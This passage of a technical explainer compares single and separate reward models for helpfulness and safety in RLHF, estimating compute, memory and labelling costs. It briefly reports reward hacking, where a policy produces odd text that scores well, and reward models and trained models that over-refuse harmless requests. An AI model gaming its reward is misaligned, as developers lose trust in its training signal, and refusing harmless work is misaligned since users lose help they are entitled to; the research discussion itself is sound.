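# One reward model or several for helpfulness and safety: compute, annotation cost and data efficiency

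## What reward models do and how they can be arranged

A pretrained language model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. One standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge samples of the model's responses, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those judgements. The reward model then scores responses to prompts, and developers use the scores to train the original language model, called the *policy*.

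Developers usually want an assistant's answers to be both helpful and safe. One reward model can cover both qualities, or each can have its own. The choice affects how much compute training needs and how many judgements people must supply. It also affects whether a small set of safety judgements can benefit from a much larger set of helpfulness judgements.

### The training loop

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, divide RLHF into three stages. The developer first fine-tunes the model on good example answers, then fits a reward model to human preferences, then runs reinforcement learning. The last stage is a loop:

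1. The policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model takes each prompt and response and returns a score.
3. A learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely.
4. The updated policy writes the next batch.

The algorithm also subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from a frozen copy of its starting point, the reference model. Without that penalty, the policy tends to produce odd text that scores well but that people wouldn't want to read, a failure known as reward hacking.

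PPO also needs a critic, a network that estimates the final score of a half-written response, which brings the total to four models. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), on an open-weight Chinese language model, describes one such run. All four models were the same size, and only the policy and the critic were updated during training. The run used about 200,000 prompts over about 400 iterations, or roughly 500 prompts per iteration. A second full-size reward model would be a fifth network, but it would add relatively little compute because it only produces scores and is never updated.

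### From comparisons to a score

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) took checkpoints of Meta's chat model and replaced the final layer, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), with one that outputs a single number. The final layer is called the *head*, and the large network beneath it is the *backbone*. The researchers started from the chat model so that the reward model would have the same knowledge as the policy, the model being trained. Otherwise, the reward model might favour confident but made-up answers.

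The training data are *comparisons*: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952, turns the two scores into a probability that a person would choose the first response. That probability is σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)), where x is the prompt, r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the negative logarithm:

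$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, \text{preferred}) - r(x, \text{rejected})\big)$$

Suppose the preferred response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model assigns the correct ranking a probability of σ(1.5), about 0.82, and the loss is 0.20. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to about 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69. The gradient is proportional to one minus the probability, which is 0.18 for the correctly ranked pair and 0.82 for the wrongly ranked one. Training therefore adjusts the weights mostly in response to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

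This loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A score of 2.0 therefore has no meaning on its own, and two reward models trained separately have no common zero. This hardly matters for ranking answers by helpfulness, but for safety a developer often wants a cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) drew that line with *pointwise labels*, which are labels on single responses. Annotators compared pairs of responses and also marked each response as safe or harmful. The safety model, called a cost model because high scores mean harm, has an extra loss term, −log σ(s · C), where C is the cost score and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a harmless one. A harmful response with a cost of 1.5 adds 0.20 to the loss, while one with a cost of −1.5 adds 1.70, so training makes zero the boundary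 between harmful and harmless responses. In three rounds of training, the cost model put between 85% and 96% of test responses on the correct side of zero.

### Why helpfulness and safety came apart

Helpfulness and safety can conflict. Dai and colleagues give the prompt "How to become a serial killer" with two responses, one that refuses and one that gives a complete, well-organized answer. The second response is more helpful, but the refusal is safer. An annotator who must say which is better overall has to decide for themselves how much weight to give each quality.

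Using only a safety score doesn't solve the problem either. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained small reward models only on harmlessness comparisons and tested them on XSTest, a set of prompts that includes harmless requests with alarming wording. The models had mostly learned to score refusals highly, so they ranked the correct response first 98.7% of the time when it was a refusal but only 5.8% of the time when it was an answer.

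Some training methods also need safety as its own signal. Safe RLHF sets the policy a constrained problem:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

Here R is the helpfulness score of response y to prompt x, C is its cost, the averages run over prompts and the policy's responses, and d sets how strict the limit is. In practice the algorithm maximises R − λC. It raises the multiplier λ while the average cost is over the limit and lowers it once the average is within the limit.

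Suppose the compliant answer above has R = 3 and C = 4, and the refusal has R = −1 and C = −2. At λ = 0 the compliant answer scores higher, 3 to −1. At λ = 1 the refusal scores higher, 1 to −1, and the switch happens at λ = 2/3. With a single blended score, λ can't adjust the balance, because the reward model has already combined the two quantities in fixed proportions. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and safety as well as a λ that changed during training.

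In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping a single reward model. They object that a limit on average cost lets many harmless responses offset a few terrible ones, and that a second model "adds complexity" because the developer must then manage two criteria. They instead concentrate the later part of training on the responses in each batch that the single reward model scores lowest.

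The first objection seems right, but it applies to averaging, and a developer could apply a stricter rule to a separate safety score too. The second holds only if the single reward reflects the safety considerations of the task, a condition that Chaudhary and colleagues state themselves. It did in their experiments, where the policy had to finish film reviews in a positive tone or continue web text without toxicity, and one ready-made classifier scored the result. Neither task included anything like the serial-killer prompt, where the more helpful answer is the harmful one. Experiments are needed to show whether one reward model can learn both helpfulness and safety for an assistant that receives such prompts.

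### Five arrangements

The choice is wider than one model or two. The arrangements differ in how much of the network the two qualities share.

| Arrangement | Shared by both qualities | Particular to each quality | Backbone passes to score one response on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed reward model | Backbone, head and score | Nothing | 1, giving one blended score |
| Shared backbone, one head per quality | Backbone | A head | 1 |
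| Shared backbone with adapters | The backbone's original weights | An adapter and usually a head | 2 |
| Fully separate models | At most the starting checkpoint | A whole model | 2 |
| Context-conditioned or generative model | All weights | An instruction in the input | 2, if asked about each in turn |

A *mixed reward model* trains on the pooled comparisons with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The balance between the qualities depends on the data, so changing it later means reweighting the data and training again. Tanwar and Atanasova give the example of a request for an email address. Their harmlessness model scored a refusal higher, in line with a privacy concern, while their helpfulness and mixed models scored the informative answer higher, the mixed model by a smaller margin. Across their tests, the mixed models' scores were closer to zero even when the ranking was right, which gives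 the policy a weaker signal.

With *one head per quality*, the backbone processes the response once and each head computes its own score from the same internal features. The developer then decides how to combine the scores. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (2026) takes a plain average of five heads. An earlier system, ArmoRM, scores 19 attributes and uses a small network to set their weights for each prompt. *Pragma-VL* (2026), which works on models that handle images as well as text, first trains a helpfulness head and a harmlessness head along with the backbone. It then freezes all three and trains a final head to turn the two scores into one preference.

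Unlike a head, an *adapter* changes the features inside the backbone, so the backbone has to run once for each quality. The usual kind, LoRA, adds a pair of thin matrices alongside some of the backbone's weight matrices and trains only the added ones. The baselines in *UniARM* (2026) include separate helpfulness and harmlessness reward models, both made by adding LoRA to the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca-7B. With the settings used there (rank 8, on three attention matrices per layer), each adapter has about 6 million weights, roughly a thousandth of the backbone's total. Those reward models steer a finished model as it generates text, but the same construction would also work for reinforcement learning.

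Touvron and colleagues built *fully separate models* for Llama 2, and Safe RLHF also uses this design. It remains current, and Chittepu and colleagues, who keep a reward model and a cost model, list several other successors to Safe RLHF. Models with separate weights can still share training data. Meta trained its safety model on a mixture with 10% helpfulness data, so even a developer who has decided on two models faces a question about transfer between datasets.

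The last arrangement is a *context-conditioned reward model*, which uses one set of weights and takes a statement of what to score as part of its input. InternLM2's developers trained their reward model on up to 2.4 million comparisons across many fields, with a different system prompt for each kind of data, and during reinforcement learning they attached the matching prompt before scoring. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) puts a written safety policy into the input and derives the score from the relative probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" as the model's next word. The training data includes pairs in which the same conversation appears under a strict and a lenient version of a rule, so that the score responds to the wording and a developer can change the rules by editing the policy.

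All of these can be *scalar* reward models, which give a number in one forward pass. A *generative reward model* writes an assessment before its verdict, which lets it use techniques such as step-by-step reasoning (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*). Writing an assessment for every response it scores takes more compute.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a single context-aware judge that labels responses to both harmful and harmless requests, without two separate questions. Safety and helpfulness still traded off. During reinforcement learning, the safety-trained model improved by 8.3% at refusing harmful requests and got 10.5% worse at complying with harmless ones, and a later training stage partly reversed both changes. These figures do not isolate the judge as the cause, but a context-aware judge was not enough to prevent the trade-off.

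### Three costs and a running example

Reward models require compute for training, compute for scoring responses, and human labelling, and the claim that two models cost twice as much as one conflates the three. Training happens once per version, and the compute it takes grows with the number of comparisons. Scoring happens throughout reinforcement learning, and its compute grows with the number of responses the policy generates multiplied by the number of passes needed to score each one. The amount of labelling depends on how many questions people answer.

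These costs can vary independently. Dai and colleagues asked annotators about helpfulness and safety on the same pairs of responses, which produced two sets of labels from one set of texts. A developer could train a single model on both sets. Jiang and colleagues generated new rules for existing labelled conversations, so their model learned to follow unfamiliar safety policies without new human labels.

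The calculations in later sections use one example. A developer has a 70-billion-parameter policy, 100,000 helpfulness comparisons and 10,000 safety comparisons, and plans a reinforcement learning run that scores 500,000 responses. For simplicity, every response in the comparisons and the run is 1,000 tokens long, including the prompt. The example doesn't fix the reward model's size, because the developer can choose it.

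One pass over all the comparisons puts 220 million tokens through a reward model. Two separate models, each trained only on its own data, process the same total, with 200 million tokens for helpfulness and 20 million for safety. But using two models doubles the tokens processed during the reinforcement learning run, from 500 million to a billion.

The helpfulness set is close in size to Anthropic's public one, which has about 122,000 comparisons. Anthropic's harmlessness set has about 44,000, so safety data are much scarcer in the example. Meta had over 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, for helpfulness and safety combined, but the responses averaged only 234 tokens.

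## Estimating the compute for training and running reward models

In the running example, a second reward model doubles the number of tokens to score during reinforcement learning. The percentage increase in total compute depends on how much compute the rest of the run uses. A developer can make a usable first estimate with two rules of thumb before renting any hardware.

### Counting operations

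Compute estimates count operations, meaning single multiplications and additions. When a token passes through a network, each weight multiplies one number and the network adds the product to a running sum. That is two operations per weight, so for a model with N weights (also called parameters) and T tokens:

$$\text{operations to score} \approx 2 \times N \times T$$

Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. At every layer it computes one set of gradients for the weights and another for the layer's inputs, and each set takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass did. That triples the total:

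$$\text{operations to train} \approx 6 \times N \times T$$

A reward model with 70 billion parameters (70B) uses 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations to score a 1,000-token response and 4.2 × 10¹⁴ to train on it. We assume that a graphics processor (GPU) completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in both cases, about 40% of the advertised peak of Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU. One GPU then scores the response in about a third of a second and trains on it in about one second. We measure whole runs in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.

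The rules leave out attention, the part of the network that relates each token to the earlier ones. The compute for attention grows with the square of the text's length. In a typical 70B model, it adds only 1 or 2% at 1,000 tokens, but at tens of thousands of tokens it is too large to leave out. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their weights on each token, N is the number of weights active per token, though all the weights still take up memory.

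### Training one reward model or two

Training compute is proportional to the number of tokens, so splitting a dataset between two models of the same size doesn't change the total. A 70B model takes 58 GPU-hours for one pass over the 200 million helpfulness tokens and 6 for the 20 million safety tokens. A single 70B model trained on both sets takes 64.

| Arrangement, all models 70B | Training tokens | GPU-hours |
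|---|---|---|
| One model on all comparisons | 220 million | 64 |
| Two models, each on its own comparisons | 200 million + 20 million | 64 |
| Two models, with helpfulness data as 10% of the safety model's mixture | 200 million + 22 million | 65 |
| Two models, each on all comparisons | 220 million + 220 million | 128 |

Two reward models take more compute than one only when some texts pass through both. Meta's recipe for its Llama 2 safety model, which uses a training mixture with one-tenth helpfulness data, would add less than one GPU-hour here. Training both models on all the data would double the compute.

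The annotation scheme can cause the same doubling. Dai and colleagues collected helpfulness and safety labels on the same pairs of responses, so both of their models had to process every text. If the developer in the running example labelled all 110,000 pairs for both helpfulness and safety, two 70B models would need 128 GPU-hours. One backbone with two heads would still need about 64, because both losses can be computed from a single pass through the backbone.

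Even the doubled figure is small compared with the compute for the reinforcement learning run. But it covers only one attempt with one pass over the data, and developers usually make several attempts.

### The reinforcement learning run

Scoring 500 million tokens with a 70B model takes 7 × 10¹⁹ operations. Generating the tokens takes the same number by the rule of thumb, but a GPU performs those operations much more slowly.

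Generation is slower than scoring because the policy writes one token at a time, since each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the GPU must move all the weights from its memory to its arithmetic units. An H100 moves about 3.35 trillion bytes per second. Each weight takes up two bytes and requires two operations per token, so a GPU generating a single response does one operation per byte moved. This limits it to 3.35 × 10¹² operations per second, under 1% of the speed assumed for scoring. Responses generated together share each read of the weights, so generating about 30 at a time would raise the limit to about 10¹⁴ operations per second.

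A reward model that scores a finished response can process all 1,000 tokens in parallel. It reads its weights from memory once for all of them, so its speed is limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth.

In *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how batch size affects generation time for an 8B model. With the model split over pairs of GPUs, producing the next token took 15.37 milliseconds for one response and 24.41 milliseconds for 128 responses at once. Throughput therefore falls when most of a batch has finished and a few long responses are still being generated. In one test, each GPU performed 13.71 trillion operations per second while the batch was full and 0.11 trillion near the end.

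Those GPUs were Nvidia A40s, which have an advertised peak of about 150 trillion operations per second, so generation ran at about 9% of peak at most. Assuming 10¹⁴ operations per second on an H100, about 10% of its peak, therefore looks reasonable for a full batch but much too high for the last few responses.

With these speeds, the running example comes out as follows.

| Phase | Operations | Operations per second per GPU | GPU-hours | Share |
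|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy generates the responses | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁴ | 194 | 44% |
| Training updates the policy | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 146 | 33% |
| Reference model processes the responses | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 49 | 11% |
| One 70B scalar reward model scores them | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 49 | 11% |
| Total | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | | 438 | |

A second 70B scalar reward model adds another 49 GPU-hours, which increases the compute for the whole run by 11%. An 8B one adds 5.6 GPU-hours, or 1.3%.

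The four phases are in the ratio 4:3:1:1. The number and length of responses cancel out, so a second scorer of the same size as the policy adds a ninth to the total whether the run covers 50,000 responses or 5 million. This fraction changes only if the models differ in size, the hardware speeds differ, or the run includes other work.

Most real runs include other work. PPO needs a 70B critic, which has to process and train on every response. This takes another 194 GPU-hours and brings the total to 632, so a second scorer then adds about 8%. Many systems also run the policy over its finished responses again to record their exact probabilities, which takes 49 GPU-hours, and some algorithms make several training passes over each batch, each taking 146 GPU-hours. The estimate also leaves out communication between GPUs, idle time and failed runs. However, it overstates compute by treating every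 token as one that the policy writes, although some belong to the prompt and take less compute to process.

In the version with a critic, generation and policy updates make up 54% of the 632 GPU-hours. This is close to the 58.9% of the time that the same two phases took in one example using the training system in *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024).

### Reward models that write

A generative reward model has to write its assessment token by token, the same slow process the policy uses. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider such written critiques particularly valuable for tasks like creative writing, where no program can check the answer.

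Suppose a 70B generative reward model writes 1,000 tokens about each response. It first reads the response, for 49 GPU-hours over the whole run, and then writes its assessment, for 194. The total is 243, five times the cost of a scalar model. With one such model, the run costs 632 GPU-hours instead of 438, and a second adds 243 more, or 38%. (The base matches the earlier total with a critic by coincidence: both add 194 GPU-hours.)

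Compute depends more on the length of the assessment than on whether there is one. Writing 100 tokens takes about 19 GPU-hours, so writing a 250-token assessment takes as much compute as reading the response. A model that only gives a verdict can use little more compute than a scalar model. For example, Jiang and colleagues' safety model gets its score from one pass over the input, without generating any text.

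The model that Li and colleagues trained judges two responses at a time, and comparing responses in pairs can further multiply the compute required. If the policy writes eight responses to each prompt, scoring them separately takes eight assessments, but comparing every possible pair takes 28, each with two responses to process. A developer can compare fewer pairs, or compare every response with one fixed reference answer, but has to choose a method before the estimate is useful.

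Scoring responses can take more compute than generating them when the reward model is much larger than the policy. *WeChat-YATT* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2025), which describes a training system from Tencent, paired a 72B generative reward model with a 1.5B policy on school mathematics problems. Each token the reward model generated took about 48 times as many operations as a token from the policy, and reward evaluation became the slowest phase. A second such reward model would nearly double the compute for the run.

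### Measured time shares

The estimate gives generation 44% of the run. Most measurements from 2025 and 2026 are higher.

Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) measured the share of training time spent generating responses in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*. They trained a 32B policy on 16 Huawei Ascend processors, with prompt and response lengths matched to recorded traffic from a Microsoft Azure service. Generation took an average of 49% of the time over the first 60 steps. This share rose to 58% when they kept the prompts and lengthened the responses to imitate extended reasoning. They also cite earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%, the last for workloads with long outputs.

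Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RLHFSpec*, put generation at more than 68.4% of the total and attribute this to the spread of response lengths. In a set of a million chatbot conversations, the median response had 378 tokens, but one in twenty had more than 1,373. A training step can't finish until the longest response does, and by then most of the GPUs have little to work on. Zhao and colleagues found the same on a mathematics dataset, where generation took between 64% and 82% of each step. For between 46% and 82% of the generation time, only one response was still running.

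The share of training time spent on generation varied most within one project. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained two models to reason in Cantonese, one with 8B weights and one with 30B, of which about 3B are active per token. They began with short arithmetic problems and a limit of 4,096 tokens, and generation took 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger. When they moved to harder, more varied tasks with a limit of 16,384 tokens, the shares rose to 81% and 87%. Some other settings also changed, but Cheng and colleagues attribute the increase to longer reasoning and to the few responses that reached the limit.

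These shares affect how much compute a second reward model adds in percentage terms. In the running example, one 70B scalar scorer takes a fifth of the time not spent on generation. If generation is slower than assumed and the times for the other phases are unchanged, the second scorer adds a smaller percentage.

| Measurement | Generation's share | Cost of a second 70B scorer in the running example if generation had this share |
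|---|---|---|
| Estimate for the running example | 44% | 11% |
| Gholipour and colleagues, recorded lengths | 49% | 10% |
| Gholipour and colleagues, longer reasoning | 58% | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | over 68% | about 6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 64–82% | 7–4% |
| Cheng and colleagues, short arithmetic | 23–37% | 15–13% |
| Cheng and colleagues, long reasoning | 81–87% | 4–3% |

The last column is a projection, since none of these projects timed a second reward model. Some had little need for even one reward model. Cheng and colleagues, for example, scored responses with programs that checked the answer, the format and the language, which took 0.003 hours over 150 steps in the arithmetic stage. They also used GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt and needs no critic. A low share for scoring in such a project can't be used to estimate how much compute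 a 70B reward model would need.

Few studies directly measure scoring by neural reward models. In *How Fast Can Reward Models Score?*, Pulipaka, Katta and Peddireddy (2026) timed the scoring step alone, but did not measure its share of a training step. They infer that the share is probably small, because an earlier study of another system put generation above 85% and the training update at about 10%, leaving roughly 5% for everything else. The inference is plausible for scalar models, but those figures come from a different configuration.

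Their own timings suggest that the assumed speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ may be too high when responses vary in length. They scored responses with small reward models on a laptop GPU with 6 gigabytes (GB) of memory. When batches of eight mixed long and short responses, the software padded the short ones and the GPU scored 10 responses per second. When they grouped responses of similar length, it scored 54. The estimate leaves out this waste because every response in the running example has the same length. A fivefold slowdown would raise each 70B scorer from 49 GPU-hours to 243, as much as a generative model that writes 1,000 tokens. Whether large models on data-centre GPUs slow down as much is untested, but sorting responses by length takes almost no extra work.

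The rule of thumb can badly underestimate the GPU time needed for generation. In its long-reasoning run, the larger Cantonese model generated 192 responses in each of 300 steps, averaging about 3,700 tokens per response. With 3B active weights, that should take under 4 GPU-hours at 10¹⁴ operations per second, but the generation phase used about 1,060. Even at the start of a step there were only 12 responses per GPU, and most of the GPUs then waited for the longest responses to finish. Scoring the responses with a 70B scalar reward model would have taken roughly 21 GPU-hours, less than 2% of the run's total of 1,223.

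Cheng and colleagues spent a further 775 GPU-hours at that stage on three failed attempts at the same run, and none of that went to scoring. In the first two attempts, the variety of the model's outputs fell by 82% and 54% on their measure. The third, for which they had raised the share of GPU memory reserved for generation, ran out of memory after two steps. Together the failures used 63% as much compute as the successful run. A developer worried about an extra 11% for a second scorer should probably worry more about how many times the run will have to restart.

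### Memory

A model that takes little compute to run can still need a lot of memory. At two bytes per weight, a 70B model takes up 140 GB, so it needs at least two 80 GB GPUs just to hold its weights.

Models in training need far more memory. Sheng and colleagues note that the reward and reference models only have to store their weights, while the policy and the critic also store gradients and the optimizer's records of past updates. A common training setup uses about 16 bytes per weight, or 1,120 GB for a 70B policy. With a reference model and one reward model, the running example needs 1,400 GB, or at least 18 GPUs. A second 70B reward model raises this to 1,540 GB and 20 GPUs. That is 10% more memory, close to the 11% increase in compute, but the second model occupies its 140 GB for as long as it stays loaded, even though it runs for only a small part of each step.

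These totals exclude working space. Training stores intermediate results for the backward pass. Generation keeps a cache for every unfinished response, so a generative reward model needs a cache too. When the permanent contents leave too little working space, the developer has to process smaller batches, which takes longer.

Wang and colleagues found that OpenRLHF, an open-source training system, could not move idle weights out of GPU memory and so had to train on smaller batches. At generation, their own system was up to 2.65 times as fast as OpenRLHF and up to 2.32 times as fast as verl, a rival system. Over the whole training step, it was up to 3.01 times as fast as OpenRLHF and up to 1.50 times as fast as verl. OpenRLHF was only slightly slower than verl at generation, and most of the gap between them came from other parts of the step.

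### Shared or separate GPUs

A second reward model can run on the same GPUs as the other models or on its own. If the models share GPUs, they run one after another, so each extra model lengthens the step. Models on separate GPUs can run in parallel, but each group of GPUs is idle whenever its model isn't running. In an example from Sheng and colleagues, the policy and the critic were on separate GPUs, and a third of their GPU time was idle.

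Suppose the running example uses 24 GPUs and handles 500 responses per step, so the run takes 1,000 steps. At the assumed speeds, each step takes 66 seconds: 29 for generation, 7 each for the reference model and the first reward model, and 22 for the policy update. The developer then adds a second 70B reward model.

| Placement of the second scorer | Length of a step | GPU-seconds per step | Increase |
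|---|---|---|---|
| No second scorer | 66 s | 1,575 | |
| On the same 24 GPUs | 73 s | 1,750 | 11% |
| On 4 extra GPUs, scoring responses as they arrive | 66 s | 1,838 | 17% |
| On 4 extra GPUs, starting after generation ends | 95 s | 2,654 | 69% |
| On 12 extra GPUs, starting after generation ends | 66 s | 2,363 | 50% |

The rows differ only in waiting time, since each requires the same computation. Four GPUs need 44 seconds to score 500 responses. If responses arrive steadily during generation, the second scorer can finish at the same time as the reference model and the first scorer, without lengthening the step. If it has to wait for the whole batch, the other 24 GPUs are idle for an extra 29 seconds. Adding twelve GPUs removes the delay, but those GPUs are then idle for more than three-quarters of every step. The overhead is therefore the 11% given by the operation count when scheduling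 is good, but careless placement can multiply it.

Sharing adds this little overhead only if all the models fit in memory together. If they don't, the developer can offload a model by moving its weights to ordinary computer memory and loading them back when needed. Wu and colleagues report that swapping a 32B model takes between 20 seconds and nearly a minute. They consider this negligible in a normal run, where generation and training take tens of minutes per step.

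In the example above, a 20-second pause on 24 GPUs would take up 480 GPU-seconds, nearly three times the 175 that the second scorer uses for its calculations. With 5,000 responses per step, the scorer would use 1,750 GPU-seconds and the pause would still take up 480. A developer who relies on offloading should therefore score in large batches.

Dynamic sampling discards a prompt when its responses all get nearly the same score, because the policy has little to learn from it, and then generates more responses. If the policy and the reward model share GPUs, each round can require another swap between them. Wu and colleagues compared full sharing with a layout that kept the policy and a generative reward model loaded on separate GPUs during generation and scoring, passed each small batch on as soon as it was ready, and then used all the GPUs for training. The separate layout cut the time for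 generating and scoring by 16 to 24%, depending on how many responses dynamic sampling rejected.

Without dynamic sampling, the system with full sharing was faster even for generative reward models. With a 1.5B reward model and a 3B policy, Wu and colleagues' system shared all 16 GPUs and took 59% less time than verl, which split them into two groups of eight. With the 72B reward model, it took 20% less time overall, although reward evaluation was slightly slower because loading such a large model took more time than the extra GPUs saved. These comparisons are between two different systems, so placement may not explain the whole difference.

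A developer might also try running two reward models on one GPU at once instead of in turn. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this on a laptop GPU, using two copies of the same model. For one of the models they tested, this was about 19 times slower than having a single copy handle all the requests, and for the other it was no faster. With eight copies, the GPU ran out of memory every time. A larger GPU would have more memory, but if each reward model keeps it fully busy, there is no spare capacity, so running them one after the other is the safer default.

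## Reducing the cost of a second reward model

The 11% estimate for a second 70B reward model assumes that both reward models are as large as the policy and score every response. Either one could instead be smaller or score only some responses. The two could also share most of their network, which saves memory and sometimes compute.

### Which responses need both scores

In Llama 2, each response got its reward from only one of the two reward models. Meta's developers tagged the prompts that might lead to unsafe answers. If the prompt was tagged or the response's safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, the safety score was the reward. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score.

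Under this rule, the safety model has to score every response to determine whether its safety score is below 0.15. If the safety model runs first, the helpfulness model can skip responses to tagged prompts and any other response that scores below the threshold.

On Meta's safety test set, the threshold flagged only 55% of the unsafe responses, though 89% of the responses it flagged were unsafe. If it misses a similar share on untagged prompts, the policy would receive a helpfulness reward for nearly half of its unsafe responses to them.

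On tagged prompts, helpfulness counts for nothing, so a curt refusal can earn as much as a useful and safe answer. OpenAI's method for GPT-5 uses both scores on such prompts. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, define the reward for a response to a safety-related prompt as

$$r = h \times s$$

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A response that fully complies with OpenAI's content rules has s = 1, and a severe violation has s = 0. The helpfulness score gives credit for direct answers, but also for useful alternatives and well-explained refusals.

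One of their examples is a request for the exact electrical set-up needed to ignite fireworks material from a distance. Suppose full instructions score 0.9 for helpfulness (h) and 0.1 for safety (s), a bare refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, and general advice on safety standards and certified equipment scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. Multiplying h by s gives rewards of 0.09, 0.10 and 0.60, so training favours the general advice. The formula only works with bounded scores, because raw Bradley-Terry scores can be negative and two negative scores would multiply to a positive reward.

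Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. The one trained on safe completions was safer on dual-use prompts, where the request could be innocent or harmful, and about as safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. It was also more helpful. But safe-completion training changes both the example answers used for fine-tuning and the reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying the scores.

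The product needs two scoring passes for each safety-related prompt, unless the response has s = 0. The reward is then zero however helpful the response is, so there is no need to run the helpfulness model.

A later system from Meta avoids double scoring. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a policy with three reward models: one for helpfulness, one for safety and one that predicts whether a user will react to a response with a heart emoji. Each model scored responses to its own set of prompts, such as adversarial prompts for the safety model, and instructions and reasoning problems for the helpfulness model. Because only one model scores each response, adding a reward model doesn't multiply the number of scoring passes.

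The table applies these rules to the 500,000 responses in the running example. It assumes that a fifth of the responses answer safety-related prompts, that the others need only a helpfulness score under the safe-completions rule, and that no response to an untagged prompt falls below Llama 2's threshold.

| Scoring rule | Helpfulness passes | Safety passes | GPU-hours, both models 70B | GPU-hours, 8B safety model |
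|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores on every response | 500,000 | 500,000 | 97 | 54 |
| Llama 2's rule | 400,000 | 500,000 | 88 | 44 |
| Both scores on safety-related prompts only | 500,000 | 100,000 | 58 | 50 |
| Separate prompts for each model | 400,000 | 100,000 | 49 | 40 |

A single 70B reward model scoring everything would take 49 GPU-hours. Two 70B models with separate prompts take no more, and even Llama 2's rule takes less if the safety model is 8B. None of these rules saves memory, because both models must still be in memory.

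With separate prompts, a response to an ordinary prompt never gets a safety score. This matters when another reward works against safety. Han and colleagues found that their emoji model sometimes gave low scores to valid refusals, because users rarely react warmly to being refused. Filtering its training data helped only marginally, so they relied on the safety reward to compensate. With helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, the policy's average safety score fell when they added the emoji reward at a weight of either 0.1 or 0.3. They varied only the emoji weight, so the experiment can't show whether scoring every response for safety would have prevented the fall.

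With an 8B safety model, scoring all 500,000 responses instead of 100,000 adds only about 4 GPU-hours, so saving compute is a poor reason to leave the other 400,000 unscored. Accuracy might be a better reason, because a safety model trained only on adversarial prompts may score ordinary conversations unreliably. Han and colleagues found it important to match the prompts to each reward model's training data. A developer who wants safety scores for every response should therefore include some ordinary conversations in the safety model's training data.

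### A smaller safety model

Han and colleagues used a policy and a helpfulness model with 70 billion parameters each, and safety and emoji models with 8 billion each. One round of reinforcement learning took one to two days on 256 H100s, or about 6,100 to 12,300 GPU-hours. Each round ran for roughly 10,000 steps with a batch size of 128, and the policy generated four responses to each prompt so that training could use the best one.

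If the batch size counts prompts, the run produces about 5.1 million responses. At 1,000 tokens each, a 70B reward model would need about 500 GPU-hours to score them all, which is 4 to 8% of the run's compute. An 8B model would need 57 GPU-hours, or less than 1%.

In the running example, an 8B safety model also cuts training from 6 GPU-hours to less than 1 and the memory for its weights from 140 GB to 16 GB, so it fits on a single GPU.

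A smaller safety reward model may make more mistakes. *Llama 2* found that larger reward models were generally more accurate when trained on the same amount of data. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating how uncertain a reward model is, found that the model's size and starting checkpoint affected performance most. Checkpoints already tuned for reward modelling worked better than generic ones. Developers may therefore recover some of the lost accuracy by starting the small safety model from an existing reward model.

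A small safety model may also have less knowledge than the policy it scores. A 70B policy can write a chemistry answer containing a working recipe that an 8B model scores as safe, and reinforcement learning would then not discourage such answers. Meta trained a production-scale model with an 8B safety scorer, but the experiments didn't vary the scorer's size. Training a 70B safety model for comparison would take only 6 GPU-hours in the running example. The developer could then run both on a sample of the policy's responses, particularly technical ones, and have people check those that the two models score differently.

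### Sharing a backbone

If the safety model needs to be large, it can share its weights with the helpfulness model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, give the number of parameters for k reward models, where M is the size of the backbone, L the size of a head and A the size of an adapter:

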